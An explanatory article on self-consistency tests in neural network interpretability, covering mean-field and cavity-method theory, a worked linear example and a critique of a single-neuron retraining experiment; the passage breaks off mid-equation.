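# Self-consistency tests that retrain parts of a neural network while the rest stays fixed

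## What does it mean to retrain one part of a network against the rest?

In a self-consistency test, a researcher takes a trained neural network, resets one small part, retrains that part while the rest stays frozen, and checks whether the original solution comes back. The retrained part, which can be a neuron, an attention head or a layer, is called the component, and the rest is called the frozen background. The network is self-consistent if components shaped by the background add up to that same background.

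The reasoning comes from mean-field theory, an approximation in which each neuron responds to the average effect of all the others. In April 2026, Dmitry and Lauren proposed the single-neuron version of the test as a tool for interpreting networks and illustrated it with one toy experiment. Their proposal appeared in *Mean field sequence*, a series of posts from the research organisation Principles of Intelligence. Experiments that reset whole layers are older.

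### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. It computes in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

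The simplest case is a network with one layer of hidden neurons, which the literature calls a two-layer network because it has two sets of weights. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, write its output as a sum over neurons. In slightly simplified notation:

$$f(x) = s \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \, \phi(w_i \cdot x)$$

Here $N$ is the number of hidden neurons, $w_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $a_i$ is its output weight, $\phi$ is the nonlinear function, and $s$ is a scale factor that shrinks as the network gets wider. This architecture is convenient for testing one neuron at a time because the neurons' contributions add up, so the rest of the network enters the output as a single sum.

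Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets, for instance as the average squared difference. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Most training also includes weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero and amounts to adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. The loss and the penalty together form the training objective.

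Some researchers add random noise to every step. This is Langevin dynamics, and in the limit of very small steps the weights $\theta$ follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\left(\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + L(\theta)\right) + \sqrt{2T}\,\xi(t)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay, $\xi$ the noise and $T$ the temperature, which sets how strong the noise is. With $T$ at zero the weights run downhill and come to rest. With $T$ above zero they keep wandering. After a long enough time, as *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) reviews, the probability of finding them at any particular setting no longer changes, and it is proportional to

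$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\left[\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + L(\theta)\right]\right).$$

Weight settings with a low objective are more likely than those with a high one, so stopping a long noisy training run draws a sample from a known distribution over weights. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, point out that Bayesian inference gives the same distribution if the weights are first assumed to follow a bell curve around zero. Göring and colleagues give the variance of that curve as $T/\lambda$, so stronger weight decay makes it narrower.

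The same formula applies to a single component. If a researcher fixes every weight except those of one neuron, the formula gives a distribution over that neuron's weights given the fixed ones, called the single-neuron distribution. Even without added noise, two training runs rarely end at the same weights because their starting points are random, so whether a solution "comes back" is usually a statistical question.

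### What a mechanistic explanation claims

Self-consistency tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks perform their computations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) takes its definition of "mechanism" from the philosophy of science, where Bechtel and Abrahamsen define it as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that explanations in the field should be causal and falsifiable.

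*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. A self-consistency test would be used in the testing stage. The review warns that neurons, heads and layers may be the wrong parts to study, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Any test that uses one of them as its component has the same problem.

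Modular addition is a good small example, and probably the best understood one. It works like addition on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2 if the clock has 12 hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 positions and then reverse-engineered it. To add $a$ and $b$, the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and uses trigonometric identities to compute the angle of the sum. It then scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. The frequency $w$ determines how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The network they studied most closely used five frequencies, numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, whose cosines reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

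An explanation like this one bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

One kind of evidence concerns what a component computes, and a researcher can gather it without changing the network. Nanda and colleagues looked for trigonometric functions in the hidden activations of a network trained on modular addition. Along each direction that the output weights read, a single sine or cosine of the summed angle accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

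Another claim is that the network uses what the component computes. A component can compute something that the rest of the network barely uses. Here, the weights that encode the input numbers carry a sizeable signal at six frequencies, but only five of them matter much later in the network. Nanda and colleagues tested for use by removing frequencies from the output. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it.

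The remaining claim is that training would produce the component again. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points. All four learned the circle method, but each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. One used 17, 32, 42 and 51, sharing only 42 with the original network. Retraining therefore reproduced the method but few of the particular frequencies, even though each network depends heavily on the ones it has. When the researchers switched off weight decay, the network memorised its training examples and did not develop the general method, so any claim about what training would produce applies only to a specific training objective.

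Those reruns retrained the whole network, so they bear on universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. A circuit is a group of components that carries out some subtask. Retraining one component while the rest stays frozen tests something narrower, which is whether training would put the same thing there again, given the rest of the network. The two tests could give different results, and the reruns don't show whether they would. If a neuron in the first network were reset, the rest of that network would already be built around frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the neuron might well return to one of them even though a fresh network would probably learn others.

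### Four things to do to a component

Researchers have four basic ways to disturb a component while keeping the rest of the network's weights fixed. Two act on activations and two on weights.

Activation patching tests whether a component's activation is enough to shift a network's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting an activation during a run with the value it had on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt but inserts, at one layer and one position, the activation recorded from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information that separates the two cases.

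Researchers can also remove a component's contribution, which is called ablation. They usually set its activation to zero, to its average, or to a random sample, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several such variants. Ablation tests whether the network can still do the task without the component's normal contribution. Patching and ablation can give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that each individual patch can flip a decision when no individual ablation does.

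Researchers can also redraw a component's weights without retraining it. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) took one layer of a trained network, either reset it to its values from before training or gave it new random ones, and measured performance with no further training. It called a layer "ambient" if performance hardly dropped and "critical" otherwise. Redrawing shows how much the network depends on the specific weights the component learned. Resampling means drawing a component's weights at random from a stated distribution while the rest of the network stays fixed. It differs from the "resample ablation" of the patching literature, which swaps activations and leaves weights unchanged.

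Researchers can also retrain the component while the rest of the network stays fixed. Only retraining directly tests whether training would produce the component again given the rest of the network, because it is the only method that lets training act on the component again. Patching and ablation can show that a neuron is indispensable to a network even if its role was an accident of one training run. A retrained neuron might also return to its old role every time, even though the network has many similar neurons and would work just as well without it.

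### The basic recipe

A self-consistency test has four steps.

1. Freeze every weight outside the component at its trained value.
2. Reset the component by giving it fresh random weights.
3. Retrain the component alone, on the original objective, until it settles.
4. Compare the result with what was there before.

Freezing stops the rest of the network from adapting. If it could change during the retraining, it might compensate for a poor component or reorganise around a new one, and the comparison in step 4 would no longer concern the original network. However, the test cannot find solutions that need several components to change together.

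For a single neuron the recipe takes a particularly simple form. Write $\hat f(x)$ for the output of the trained network and $y(x)$ for the target. The residual is the error that remains, $r(x) = y(x) - \hat f(x)$. Now add a test neuron, a freshly initialised neuron with output $g(x)$, next to the frozen background. With squared error as the loss, training it means making

$$\big(y(x) - \hat f(x) - g(x)\big)^2 = \big(r(x) - g(x)\big)^2$$

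small on average over the inputs. Training a neuron in the company of a frozen network is therefore the same as training it alone with the residual as its target. Dmitry and Lauren do exactly this. They do not take an old neuron out first, and in a very wide network this should make little difference, because one neuron among thousands contributes almost nothing to the total. A layer is another matter. Nothing downstream works without it, so the researcher has to reset the layer itself and train it in place.

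The objective in step 3 has to match the original closely. A component retrained without weight decay, or on different data, may reach a different solution for reasons unrelated to the background. The modular-addition network, for example, did not learn its general method without weight decay.

### What counts as the same solution

Step 4 is less straightforward than it looks, because "the same solution" has at least four meanings.

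The strictest criterion is that the retrained part has the same weights as the original. This is nearly useless for whole layers because relabeling a layer's neurons, together with their connections, doesn't change the output, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) sets out. Researchers therefore find the best matching between neurons before comparing weights. Even for a single neuron, different weights can be equivalent. If $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$, flipping the sign of both the input weights and the output weight leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged.

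In a looser sense, two networks are the same if their weights have the same distribution. A two-layer network is then described by how its neurons are spread over the possible values of $a$ and $w$, which *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) writes as a joint distribution $\rho(a, w)$. Reordering the neurons doesn't change $\rho$, and two networks can have the same $\rho$ without having a single neuron in common.

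"The same" can also mean having the same function. This can be tested by comparing the outputs of whole networks or the activations of a component across inputs, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) calls functional and representational similarity, respectively. In *Assign and Add* (2026), for example, the input sum to neuron 70 of a separately trained arithmetic model, plotted over all pairs of numbers, almost perfectly matches the wave of frequency 11 that an earlier theoretical construction predicts.

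The weakest sense in which a retrained component can match the original is that the network reaches the same loss. Nanda and colleagues' four rerun networks had practically identical test losses, between 2.05 and 2.33 times $10^{-7}$, but used different frequencies. Restoring the loss therefore shows that a retrained component can do the job, but not that it does the job in the same way as the original.

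Agreement in a stricter sense mostly implies agreement in the looser ones, but not the reverse. Identical weights give an identical function, which gives the same loss on the same data. Two wide two-layer networks whose neurons follow the same distribution also compute nearly the same function, because each network's output is close to an average over that distribution.

Some researchers would add the same algorithm to the list, but whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how abstractly one describes it. Some networks that learn modular addition add the two inputs' angles, while others average their points on the circle. Earlier work treated these as different mechanisms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out one abstract procedure, in which groups of neurons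 at different frequencies each narrow down the answer and the output combines their results. On their account, two networks can differ in frequencies and circuits and still have learned the same algorithm. A self-consistency test would be far easier to pass if any version of that procedure counted as a return than if the original frequencies had to reappear, so a researcher needs to fix the standard before looking at the result.

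Dmitry and Lauren compared distributions and losses. They could not compare a distribution with a single retrained neuron, so they trained 2,048 test neurons, each separately against the same frozen background.

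## Why would a neuron trained alone resemble the neurons trained together?

Dmitry and Lauren's 2,048 test neurons never interacted with one another, yet their weights formed the same pattern as the weights of the original network's neurons. According to mean-field theory, this happens because the original neurons hardly interacted as individuals either. In a very wide network, each neuron responds to the combined output of all the others, and a test neuron trained against the frozen background responds to practically the same combined output.

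### The loop between background and neuron

The argument rests on the assumptions that the background determines how each small part behaves, at least statistically, and that the background is the sum of those parts. Dmitry and Lauren illustrate this with a bakery. A recession or a rise in property prices can close a bakery, but one bakery closing has almost no effect on the economy, even though the economy consists of bakeries and other businesses like them.

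Each assumption gives an equation, one for calculating the distribution over parts from a background and one for adding up the parts to get a background. A background is self-consistent if applying both equations in turn leaves it unchanged, which makes it a fixed point.

The assumption that the background determines each part is the weaker of the two, as Dmitry and Lauren acknowledge. It tends to fail where each part depends on only a few neighbours. For example, a rare good that is hard to transport has no single price, whereas drivers who can reach dozens of petrol stations face roughly one market price. Neurons in a fully connected network are more like the petrol stations, because they all contribute to the same outputs.

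### Magnets and cavities

The loop comes from the physics of magnets. Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss developed a mean-field theory of magnetism, which *Theories of Matter* (2010) restates for a model in which every atom has a spin $\sigma$ of either $+1$ or $-1$. Each spin is subject to an external field $h$ plus a field from its neighbours, whose strength is $K$ times the sum of their spins. An exact calculation is hard because the neighbours depend on their own neighbours, including the spin in question. Mean-field theory replaces each neighbour with its average, which gives

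$$\langle\sigma\rangle = \tanh\Big(h + K\sum_{\text{neighbours}}\langle\sigma_s\rangle\Big),$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from $-1$ to $1$.

Suppose there is no external field and every spin has $z$ neighbours and the same average $m$. The equation becomes $m = \tanh(Kzm)$. If $Kz = 1.5$, substituting $m = 0.5$ on the right gives 0.64, so a magnet with that average would not be self-consistent. Substituting 0.86 gives 0.86, and $-0.86$ and zero also satisfy the equation, so a system can have several self-consistent states.

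Replacing the neighbours with their averages ignores the chosen spin's influence on them. Physicists developed the cavity method to account for this influence. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) explains the method with a network of model neurons that switch between $+1$ and $-1$ and have fixed random connections. (In the theory of training, the weights fluctuate and the training data stay fixed.) The input to neuron 1 is a weighted sum over all the other neurons. This sum would follow a bell curve if its terms were nearly independent, but neuron 1 influences them all, which makes them correlated.

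The solution is to take neuron 1 out, which leaves a "cavity", and work out what input the other neurons would send there in its absence. That input does follow a bell curve, so the physicist can put the neuron back and calculate its average activity. Neuron 1 wasn't special, so the same calculation must hold for every neuron, and the predicted activity must match the activity assumed at the start. Advani and colleagues point out that this simple version works only if the network's likely states form a single group, because with several separate groups the other neurons remain correlated even with neuron 1 gone.

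Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, apply the method to learning in four steps:

1. Start with a system that has already settled.
2. Add one new variable, which disturbs the existing ones.
3. Write down how the new variable responds to the others, including the changes it caused in them.
4. Average over the random data and solve for values that are consistent.

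A naive mean-field calculation leaves out the changes in step 3. To show why they matter, Clark and Sompolinsky ask how many random points a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, can classify correctly. The naive calculation gives the right answer, but it also implies two contradictory formulas for it, one based on the average of a set of internal variables and the other on the average of their squares. Including those changes removes the contradiction. A mean-field theory can therefore predict a system's overall performance correctly and still be wrong about its internal variables, which is a reason to compare weights as well as losses in a self-consistency test.

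Researchers still use the method in this form. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) adds a neuron to a large network, calculates how the neuron disturbs the network and how that disturbance acts back on the neuron, and then closes the equations self-consistently.

A single-neuron test is much like a cavity calculation done by experiment, except that the frozen background can't react. How much this matters depends on the strength of the connections. In the random networks above, each connection has a strength of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. A new neuron shifts each of the $N$ others by about that much, and the shifts return through connections of the same strength, so their total effect on the new neuron is about $N \times 1/N$, which doesn't shrink as the network grows. In a two-layer network that averages its neurons' outputs, a new neuron changes the residual by only about $1/N$.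 The other neurons' combined reactions change it by about as much, and both changes are negligible in a wide enough network.

### How independent neurons can cooperate

Neurons drawn independently from one distribution can still divide up a task, because they are independent only given the background. Dmitry and Lauren call this assumption conditional independence, which means that once the background is known, knowing one neuron's weights gives almost no further information about another's.

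Suppose a network has to multiply two inputs and each neuron can only square a weighted sum of them. No single neuron can do this, but two kinds of neuron can do it together, because

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The single-neuron distribution then has two clusters, one of neurons that square the sum and one of neurons that square the difference, with output weights of opposite sign. Independent draws fall into both clusters, and a large sample contains them in the right proportions. The background keeps the proportions right because if it contained too much of $(x_1+x_2)^2$, the residual would contain a negative amount of that term, and a new neuron that added more would increase the error. Each neuron depends on the others only through the residual.

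Mathematicians have proved that the neurons in wide two-layer networks trained with noise become independent in this sense. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) bounds the gap between the joint distribution of $N$ neurons and that of $N$ independent draws from the limiting distribution. With long training, the bound falls to a constant divided by $N$, which goes to zero as the network widens. The proof assumes technical conditions on the loss and the network.

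### From the whole network to one neuron

Göring and colleagues derive the single-neuron distribution for a two-layer network in which the scale factor $s$ in front of the sum over neurons is $1/N^{\gamma}$. The exponent $\gamma$ determines how quickly each neuron's share of the output shrinks as the width $N$ grows. Training uses squared error, weight decay and noise, so the long-run distribution over all the weights is the one given earlier. In slightly simplified notation, its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

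$$-\ln p = \sum_i\left(\frac{a_i^2}{2\sigma_a^2}+\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_w^2}\right)+\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}\Big\langle\big(f(x)-y(x)\big)^2\Big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the training inputs, $\kappa^2$ is the noise level, and $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ are the variances that come from weight decay.

The next step is to insert the sum for $f$ and multiply out the square. Writing $\phi_i$ for $\phi(w_i\cdot x)$, the error term becomes

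$$\frac{1}{2\kappa^2N^{2\gamma}}\sum_i a_i^2\langle\phi_i^2\rangle+\frac{1}{2\kappa^2N^{2\gamma}}\sum_{i\neq j}a_ia_j\langle\phi_i\phi_j\rangle-\frac{1}{\kappa^2N^{\gamma}}\sum_i a_i\langle\phi_i\,y\rangle$$

plus a constant. The term with $y$ favours neurons whose activations correlate with the target. The term with $\phi_i^2$, called the self-energy, penalises large activations. The term with $\phi_i\phi_j$ couples every neuron to every other, and it makes the full distribution intractable.

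The mean-field approximation deals with this coupling. For any one neuron, the coupling terms amount to its own activation multiplied by the summed output of the rest. Göring and colleagues replace that sum with the network's average output, $\bar f(x)$. The coupling and the target then combine into the residual $r(x) = y(x)-\bar f(x)$, and a single neuron's weights follow

$$-\ln p(a,w)=\frac{a^2}{2\sigma_a^2}+\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\sigma_w^2}+\frac{a^2}{2\kappa^2N^{2\gamma}}\big\langle\phi(w\cdot x)^2\big\rangle-\frac{a}{\kappa^2N^{\gamma}}\big\langle\phi(w\cdot x)\,r(x)\big\rangle,$$

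again up to a constant. The other neurons now enter only through $r$. To close the loop, neurons drawn from this distribution have to reproduce the output that the calculation assumed:

$$\bar f(x)=N^{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(a,w)\sim p}\big[a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\big].$$

A test neuron follows the same formula. If its output is $g$, its squared error is $(r-g)^2 = r^2-2rg+g^2$. The $-2rg$ term is the coupling to the residual, and $g^2$ is the self-energy. A test neuron trained with the original noise and weight decay therefore settles into the single-neuron distribution, with the trained network's actual output in place of $\bar f$.

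The self-energy, a neuron's own effect on the error it is trained to reduce, drops out as the network's width $N$ grows. It shrinks as $1/N^{2\gamma}$, while the coupling to the residual shrinks only as $1/N^{\gamma}$. At a fixed noise level, however, the coupling fades too. Göring and colleagues show that with $\gamma = 1/2$ each neuron's distribution then returns to the bell curve that weight decay alone would give. The network can still fit the target because many tiny shifts add up, but its neurons no longer learn anything recognisable, so comparing their weights would reveal almost nothing.

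The noise has to shrink as the network grows to preserve the coupling. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\kappa^2$ proportional to $1/N$, the coupling stays the same size at every width while the self-energy falls as $1/N$. The single-neuron test makes most sense under this scaling, because each neuron depends on the data but has a negligible effect on the residual.

The mathematical literature calls the distribution that a background induces its "proximal Gibbs distribution", as in *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks* (2024). This distribution would be the best one if the loss changed linearly as the neurons change, which amounts to ignoring their effect on the residual. In the optimal network, the neurons follow the distribution that they induce.

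### A worked example

With linear neurons, the equations are simple enough to solve by hand. Take a network with one input and the output

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_iw_i\,x,$$

and train it to reproduce its input, so that the target is $x$. Let $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=1$, let $k$ be the strength of weight decay and $T$ the temperature of the noise. The loss is $N/2$ times the mean squared error, where the factor $N$ keeps the coupling from fading.

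The residual is $r\,x$, where $r$ is one minus the average of $a_iw_i$. When $N$ is large, one neuron has the energy

$$V(a,w)=-r\,aw+\frac k2\,(a^2+w^2),$$

and its weights follow a distribution proportional to $e^{-V/T}$. The residual favours neurons whose $a$ and $w$ are large and have the same sign, while weight decay favours small weights. If $r$ is less than $k$, the result is a stretched two-dimensional bell curve. Its variance is $T/(k-r)$ along the line $a=w$ and $T/(k+r)$ across it. Half the difference between the two variances is the average of $aw$, so

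$$\mathbb{E}[aw]=\frac{T\,r}{k^2-r^2}.$$

For the network to be self-consistent, this average must equal $1-r$. With $k=0.1$ and $T=0.01$, the solution is $r\approx0.095$, and the network's output is about $0.905x$. This is the only solution because, as $r$ rises from zero to $k$, the average of $aw$ rises from zero without limit while $1-r$ falls.

A researcher could also freeze a wrong background and train test neurons against it. The table gives the average these neurons would reach in a very wide network.

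| Frozen background | Residual coefficient $r$ | Average of $aw$ among test neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $0.95x$ | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| $0.91x$ | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| $0.90537x$ | 0.09463 | 0.905 |
| $0.901x$ | 0.099 | 5.0 |
| $0.5x$ | 0.5 | grows without limit |

Neurons trained against a fixed background reproduce that background only if it is self-consistent. Against $0.95x$, too little error remains to sustain large weights. Against $0.5x$, the remaining error pushes the weights up more strongly than weight decay shrinks them, so they keep growing. In a network of finite width, the self-energy would eventually stop this growth, but only once a single neuron was supplying about $0.4x$.

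In this example, the test is very sensitive to the background. Near the solution, changing the background by $0.001x$ changes the test neurons' average by about 0.17. Repeatedly replacing the background with freshly trained neurons would therefore not lead to the solution, even though the solution passes the test. Starting from $0.91x$, one round gives $0.47x$, and in the next the weights grow without limit. Ordinary training avoids this because the neurons change together in small steps and the residual shrinks as they grow.

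The example also shows that a network may need to be very wide before a neuron's effect on its own residual can be ignored. In a network of 100 neurons, removing one average neuron raises $r$ from 0.095 to about 0.104, which is above $k$, so ignoring the effect would be a serious error. With 10,000 neurons, removing one changes $r$ by less than 0.0001.

### Why neurons trained on the error rebuild the function

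In the single-neuron test, the neurons train only on what the original network got wrong, which is $0.095x$ in the example. Yet when combined into a new network, they produce $0.905x$, almost the whole target.

The resemblance comes mostly from weight decay. Weight decay shrinks a neuron's weights, so they stay large only if some remaining error pushes them to grow. In the trained network, the residual of $0.095x$ provides that push for all the original neurons. A test neuron trained against the same residual, with the same weight decay and noise, ends up with weights of the same typical size. If the network fitted the target perfectly, there would be no residual, and the average of $aw$ among the test neurons would be zero. Göring and colleagues give a corresponding equation for nonlinear networks that learn a single pattern, where the strength of the learned pattern is proportional to the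 part the network has not learned.

The result also depends on training the test neurons separately. No test neuron reduces the error that the others train on, so each responds to the full $0.095x$. If $N$ new neurons trained together on that residual, they would share it, and their combined output would be only about $0.052x$. The separately trained neurons also have to replace the old ones, because adding them to the original network would give roughly $1.81x$, which is far too much.

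### What happens without noise

Most networks train without deliberately added noise. In the example, as $T$ falls to zero, $r$ rises to exactly $k$, and the network's output becomes $(1-k)x$, or $0.9x$. This is the lowest value that the training objective can reach. A single neuron's energy is then

$$V(a,w)=\frac k2\,(a-w)^2.$$

Every neuron with $a=w$ has the minimum energy of zero. The network is in equilibrium, since changing any one neuron cannot improve the objective. But nothing makes a small test neuron grow, because a neuron with both weights at zero has the same energy as one with both weights at 1. Gradient descent reduces the difference between $a$ and $w$ and leaves their sum unchanged, so a test neuron that starts at $a=0.03$ and $w=0.01$ ends with both weights at 0.02.

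If the test neurons start with random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average $aw$ ends at 0.005, compared with 0.9 in the original network, so the test fails even though the network is perfectly trained. With a starting standard deviation of 1.34, the average would be 0.9 and the test would appear to pass, but only because of the researcher's choice of starting weights.

The original neurons grew because they were trained against a larger residual. At the start of training, $r$ was close to 1, far above $k$, and the sum $a+w$ grew at the rate $r-k$ in every neuron. If those neurons also started with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sums grew about 13-fold before $r$ fell to $k$ and the growth stopped. A test neuron introduced afterwards misses that period. If a researcher instead trained it against the residual recorded throughout the original training, it would grow by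 the same factor, and a population of such neurons would match the original.

The problem also affects ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all of a ReLU neuron's weights multiplies its energy $V$ by four. In a very wide network at its noise-free optimum, no neuron can have negative energy, since adding a few such neurons would improve the objective. The squared length of a test neuron's weights therefore changes at a rate of $-4V$, so it can shrink or stay the same but never grow. The argument doesn't apply to neurons with bounded activations, like those in Dmitry and Lauren's experiment, because doubling their weights does not always double their output.

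Noise solves the problem by gradually erasing the effect of the starting weights, but this can take a long time. In the example with $T=0.01$, the difference between $a$ and $w$ settles after about 5 units of training time, while their sum takes about 190 units, or 19,000 steps at a step size of 0.01. If test neurons started near zero and the researcher stopped training after 20 units, their average $aw$ would be only about 0.15 instead of 0.905. The background would appear to fail the test because the test neurons had not trained for long enough.

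## How is the single-neuron test run, and what has it shown?

Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan got a clear positive result from their toy experiment, but their account leaves out most of the details another researcher would need to repeat the experiment or judge how close the match was.

### The clover experiment

Dmitry and Lauren trained a wide two-layer network that takes a pair of numbers as input. They used infinite data, so there was no fixed set of examples to memorise. The activation function is bounded, so growing a neuron's input weights cannot make its activation arbitrarily large. In *Generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob (2026) explains that his theoretical work assumes bounded activations to rule out specialisation, where a few neurons carry a function that the others do not share.

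With two inputs, each hidden neuron has two input weights and can be drawn as a point on a plane. In the trained network, these points formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf. The multiplication example in the previous section suggests how a task can produce this shape. If neurons respond only to positive sums, multiplication requires neurons for $x_1+x_2$, for $x_1-x_2$ and for the negative of each, which gives the cloud four lobes. Dmitry and Lauren take the clover as a sign that their network is well outside the Gaussian process regime, in which the hidden neurons' weights in a very wide network stay close to their initial bell-curve distribution.

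They then froze the network and trained the 2,048 test neurons against it, each from its own random start. The test neurons formed the same clover, and a new network built from them had what Dmitry and Lauren call "very similar loss".

The plot shows only the input weights $w$. The output weights $a$ affect the network's function only through their average at each value of $w$, and a similar loss is evidence that these averages are about right. Neither the plot nor the loss shows whether the output weights are spread around their averages as they were in the original network.

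As a control, Dmitry and Lauren trained test neurons against a wrong background, a network closer to the Gaussian process regime than the original trained network. This time the two clouds did not align, so test neurons do not automatically reproduce whatever background they train against.

A match is also informative because the test can, in principle, distinguish networks that have identical outputs. The background affects a test neuron only through the residual, so two networks with the same output but different neurons give it exactly the same training problem. Test neurons would form the same cloud against both networks, and that cloud can match at most one of them.

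### What the published account leaves out

Dmitry and Lauren judged the match between the clouds by eye. They report no loss values, no measured distance between the clouds and no repeat runs with different random seeds. They also don't specify the noise, the weight decay, the starting distribution, the scale of a test neuron's output or the length of training. In the linear example of the previous section, the starting weights or the training time alone could decide whether the test passed.

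They promised a code repository and a second post with the experimental details, but neither seems to have appeared by mid-2026. In *Generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob still mentions "future posts with Lauren". PIRAMID, the research division of Principles of Intelligence where Vaintrob leads work on learning theory, has published a progress report. The report lists a theoretical paper on network width and a post on superposition, but no follow-up to the single-neuron test. The code it links to is for a different project on synthetic data.

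### A fuller procedure

The table's middle column describes what Dmitry and Lauren did. The right-hand column contains inferences from mean-field theory and ordinary statistics, which they do not report trying.

| Step | April 2026 experiment | Inferred refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the background | Complete trained network | Take out one original neuron for each test neuron; average the output over many moments of a noisy run |
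| Initialise test neurons | At random | Use the original starting distribution, then a second one as a check |
| Train test neurons | Each alone, on the residual | Keep the original noise, weight decay and output scale |
| Choose their number | 2,048 | Train enough to make sampling error small |
| Compare the clouds | By eye, using input weights | Calculate a distance that includes output weights |
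| Recombine | One new network, loss compared | Average the neurons' outputs and compare whole functions |
| Use a wrong background | One, closer to the Gaussian process regime | Use several, from slightly to badly wrong |
| Repeat with new seeds | Not reported | Train several original networks |
| Repeat the loop | Not reported | Update the background in small steps |

Removing an original neuron makes a difference only in narrower networks, but it is easy to do, since the researcher subtracts one neuron's output from the frozen sum.

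Averaging the background matters if the original training was noisy, because the network fluctuates and freezing it captures only one moment. In the linear example, with 100,000 neurons, the coefficient of the network's output fluctuates by only about 0.0003, but test neurons are so sensitive to the residual that this shifts their average $aw$ by about 0.05, or 6%. This example is unusually sensitive, but a researcher cannot know in advance how sensitive a new task will be.

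The output scale is easy to get wrong and affects the result, so "trained on the residual" is an incomplete description of the experiment. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) uses a network whose output is the average of its $N$ neurons' contributions, and multiplies the mean squared error by $N\beta$, where $\beta$ is a fixed inverse temperature. Under this scaling, described in the previous section, the coupling to the residual keeps its strength at every width, while the self-energy shrinks as the width grows. If the researcher instead treats the test neuron as a small network of its own, with output $a\phi$ and an error multiplied by $\beta$, the coupling stays the same but the self-energy becomes $N$ times as large. The neuron can then cancel the residual by itself, and it stops growing once it has done so. In the linear example,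 this would hold the average of $aw$ below 0.1, whereas the correct scaling gives 0.905.

Weight decay and noise should also match the original training, since a test without noise can fail even against a perfectly trained background. Repeating the test from a second starting distribution helps check whether training lasted long enough. If test neurons that start near zero and test neurons that start with large weights end up with the same distribution, it probably did. Otherwise, the result still depends on the researcher's choice of starting weights.

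A reader of the post asked whether Dmitry and Lauren had recombined the neurons by just summing their outputs. With the scaling above, the new network must divide that sum by the number of test neurons, which can differ from the width of the original network.

Even then, the recombined network will be less accurate than the original on average, because the original network's neurons trained together and compensated for one another's deviations. In the linear example, $aw$ has an average of 0.905 and a standard deviation of 1.32 across neurons. The average over 2,048 independent test neurons therefore has a standard deviation of 0.029, about 13 times that of a jointly trained network of the same size. A deviation of that size would change the squared error from 0.009 to 0.004 or 0.015, depending on its direction. So even when the background is exactly right, a "similar" loss could be half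 the original or nearly double it. Training more test neurons narrows this range.

### Measuring the distance between two clouds

A plot is enough to compare the original and test neurons when each has two weights, but not when each has twenty. One alternative is the Wasserstein distance. The researcher pairs each original neuron with one test neuron so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. This average is how far the test neurons would have to move, on average, to match the original ones.

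Another option is the energy distance. Write $\theta$ for the weights $(a,w)$ of an original neuron and $\theta'$ for those of a test neuron. Then

$$D^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta'_1-\theta'_2\rVert,$$

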